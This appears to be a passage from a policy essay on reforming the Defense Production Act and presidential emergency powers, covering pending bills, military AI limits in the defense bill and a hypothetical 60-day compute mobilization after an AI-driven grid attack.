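The DPA Modernization Act would limit compulsory orders more than any other pending bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would let a president prioritize government orders only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but as of August it had no companion bill in the Senate.

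The new condition is weaker than it looks because the president declares national emergencies himself, and dozens are already in force. Because the military routinely uses rated orders, he would also have a good reason to keep a suitable emergency in force permanently. The bill would also make purchases easier. It would raise the carryover limit for the act's fund from $750 million to $2 billion, enough for about 67,000 processors at Dodge's price. It would remove the requirement for an act of Congress to approve large purchases, although the president could no longer waive the requirement to notify Congress of large loans.

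*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), proposed by Representative Gary Palmer, would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 without new conditions. That would leave the act's definition of "national defense" as broad as it is now. On October 22 Trump found that oil production and refining were essential to national defense, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes the act as a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

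Emergency-powers reform has had support in both parties but little success. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act of 2019 would have ended most emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. A Senate committee backed a similar bill by Rand Paul in 2024, but it never became law. Neither bill by itself would restrict rated orders, because those orders don't currently require an emergency. A 30-day limit combined with the DPA Modernization Act could restrict them considerably.

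The annual defense bill contains the main limits on military AI. The Senate committee's version would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, records of how they select targets, and a database of failures, and it would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this version's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. Those protections would matter most to a faction that wanted to watch its opponents.

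The House passed its version of the defense bill 216–212 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its version. In mid-November the committees were still negotiating, and a final vote was unlikely before December, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). All these bills expire if they haven't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

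Democrats will then control the committees. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind most of the Senate's AI provisions, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Adam Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee and plans to examine contracts and financial support for private companies. Elizabeth Warren, who questioned the Pentagon's AI agreements, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles the Defense Production Act. Paul will lose the chair of the committee that approved his emergency-powers bill.

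As of November 12, Democrats had won at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, 55 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so they would need about 35 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans. Their best opportunity is probably to attach safeguards to the next renewal of the Defense Production Act, because Trump would lose most of the act's powers if he vetoed the renewal.

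### The cost of delay

In a war, some of these safeguards could do serious harm. An enemy's AI system might attack power grids and hospitals within hours, and the government might need one lab's model on another company's machines the same day. Notice to Congress could leak. A company might sue to stall, or wait for the 60 days to run out.

Congress can also let a useful power lapse during an unrelated dispute. A law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks has lapsed twice in this way since the fall of 2025, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry groups warned that another lapse would endanger a new Treasury clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked for an extension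 to 2035.

These are good reasons to put most of the checks after an order takes effect. However, expiry and prompt notice would not have kept President Wilson from putting the railroads under one manager in two days in 1917. Making irreversible orders wait for a judge has a drawback, but it should rarely matter, because the government can usually use a model without holding a copy of it.

### Sixty days of mobilization

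Suppose that on March 1 an AI-driven attack shuts down part of the power grid. The president orders a cloud company to lend a quarter of its accelerators to a frontier lab, and orders the lab to use its model to find the weaknesses the attackers are exploiting.

1. Both companies start immediately. The weights stay on machines that the lab controls, and the government pays the usual prices.
2. By March 3 the committees have the text of the order and the companies have their receipts.
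3. By March 31 a court has ruled on any challenge. The companies keep working in the meantime.
4. On April 30 the order ends unless Congress has approved it. The approval bill gets a guaranteed vote that no senator can filibuster, and each approval lasts up to six months.
5. When the order ends, the cloud company takes back its machines, the companies delete what they learned from each other, and an outside auditor checks their work.

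Sixty days would be too short for a long war, since the Manhattan Project needed more than two years to deliver plutonium. If Congress had declared war, the first period could be six months, with yearly approvals after that.

To keep the arrangement from becoming permanent, the law could forbid the government to take shares or board seats in exchange for lifting an order. Any exception to the ownership rules would end when the order does, and companies that had merged under it would have to separate again.

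Sixty days might also be long enough for a faction to spy on its opponents before an election. The law should therefore ban some uses from the first day, starting with surveillance of political opponents. The lab would be the first to notice a violation if it still ran the model and its staff could see the government's requests.
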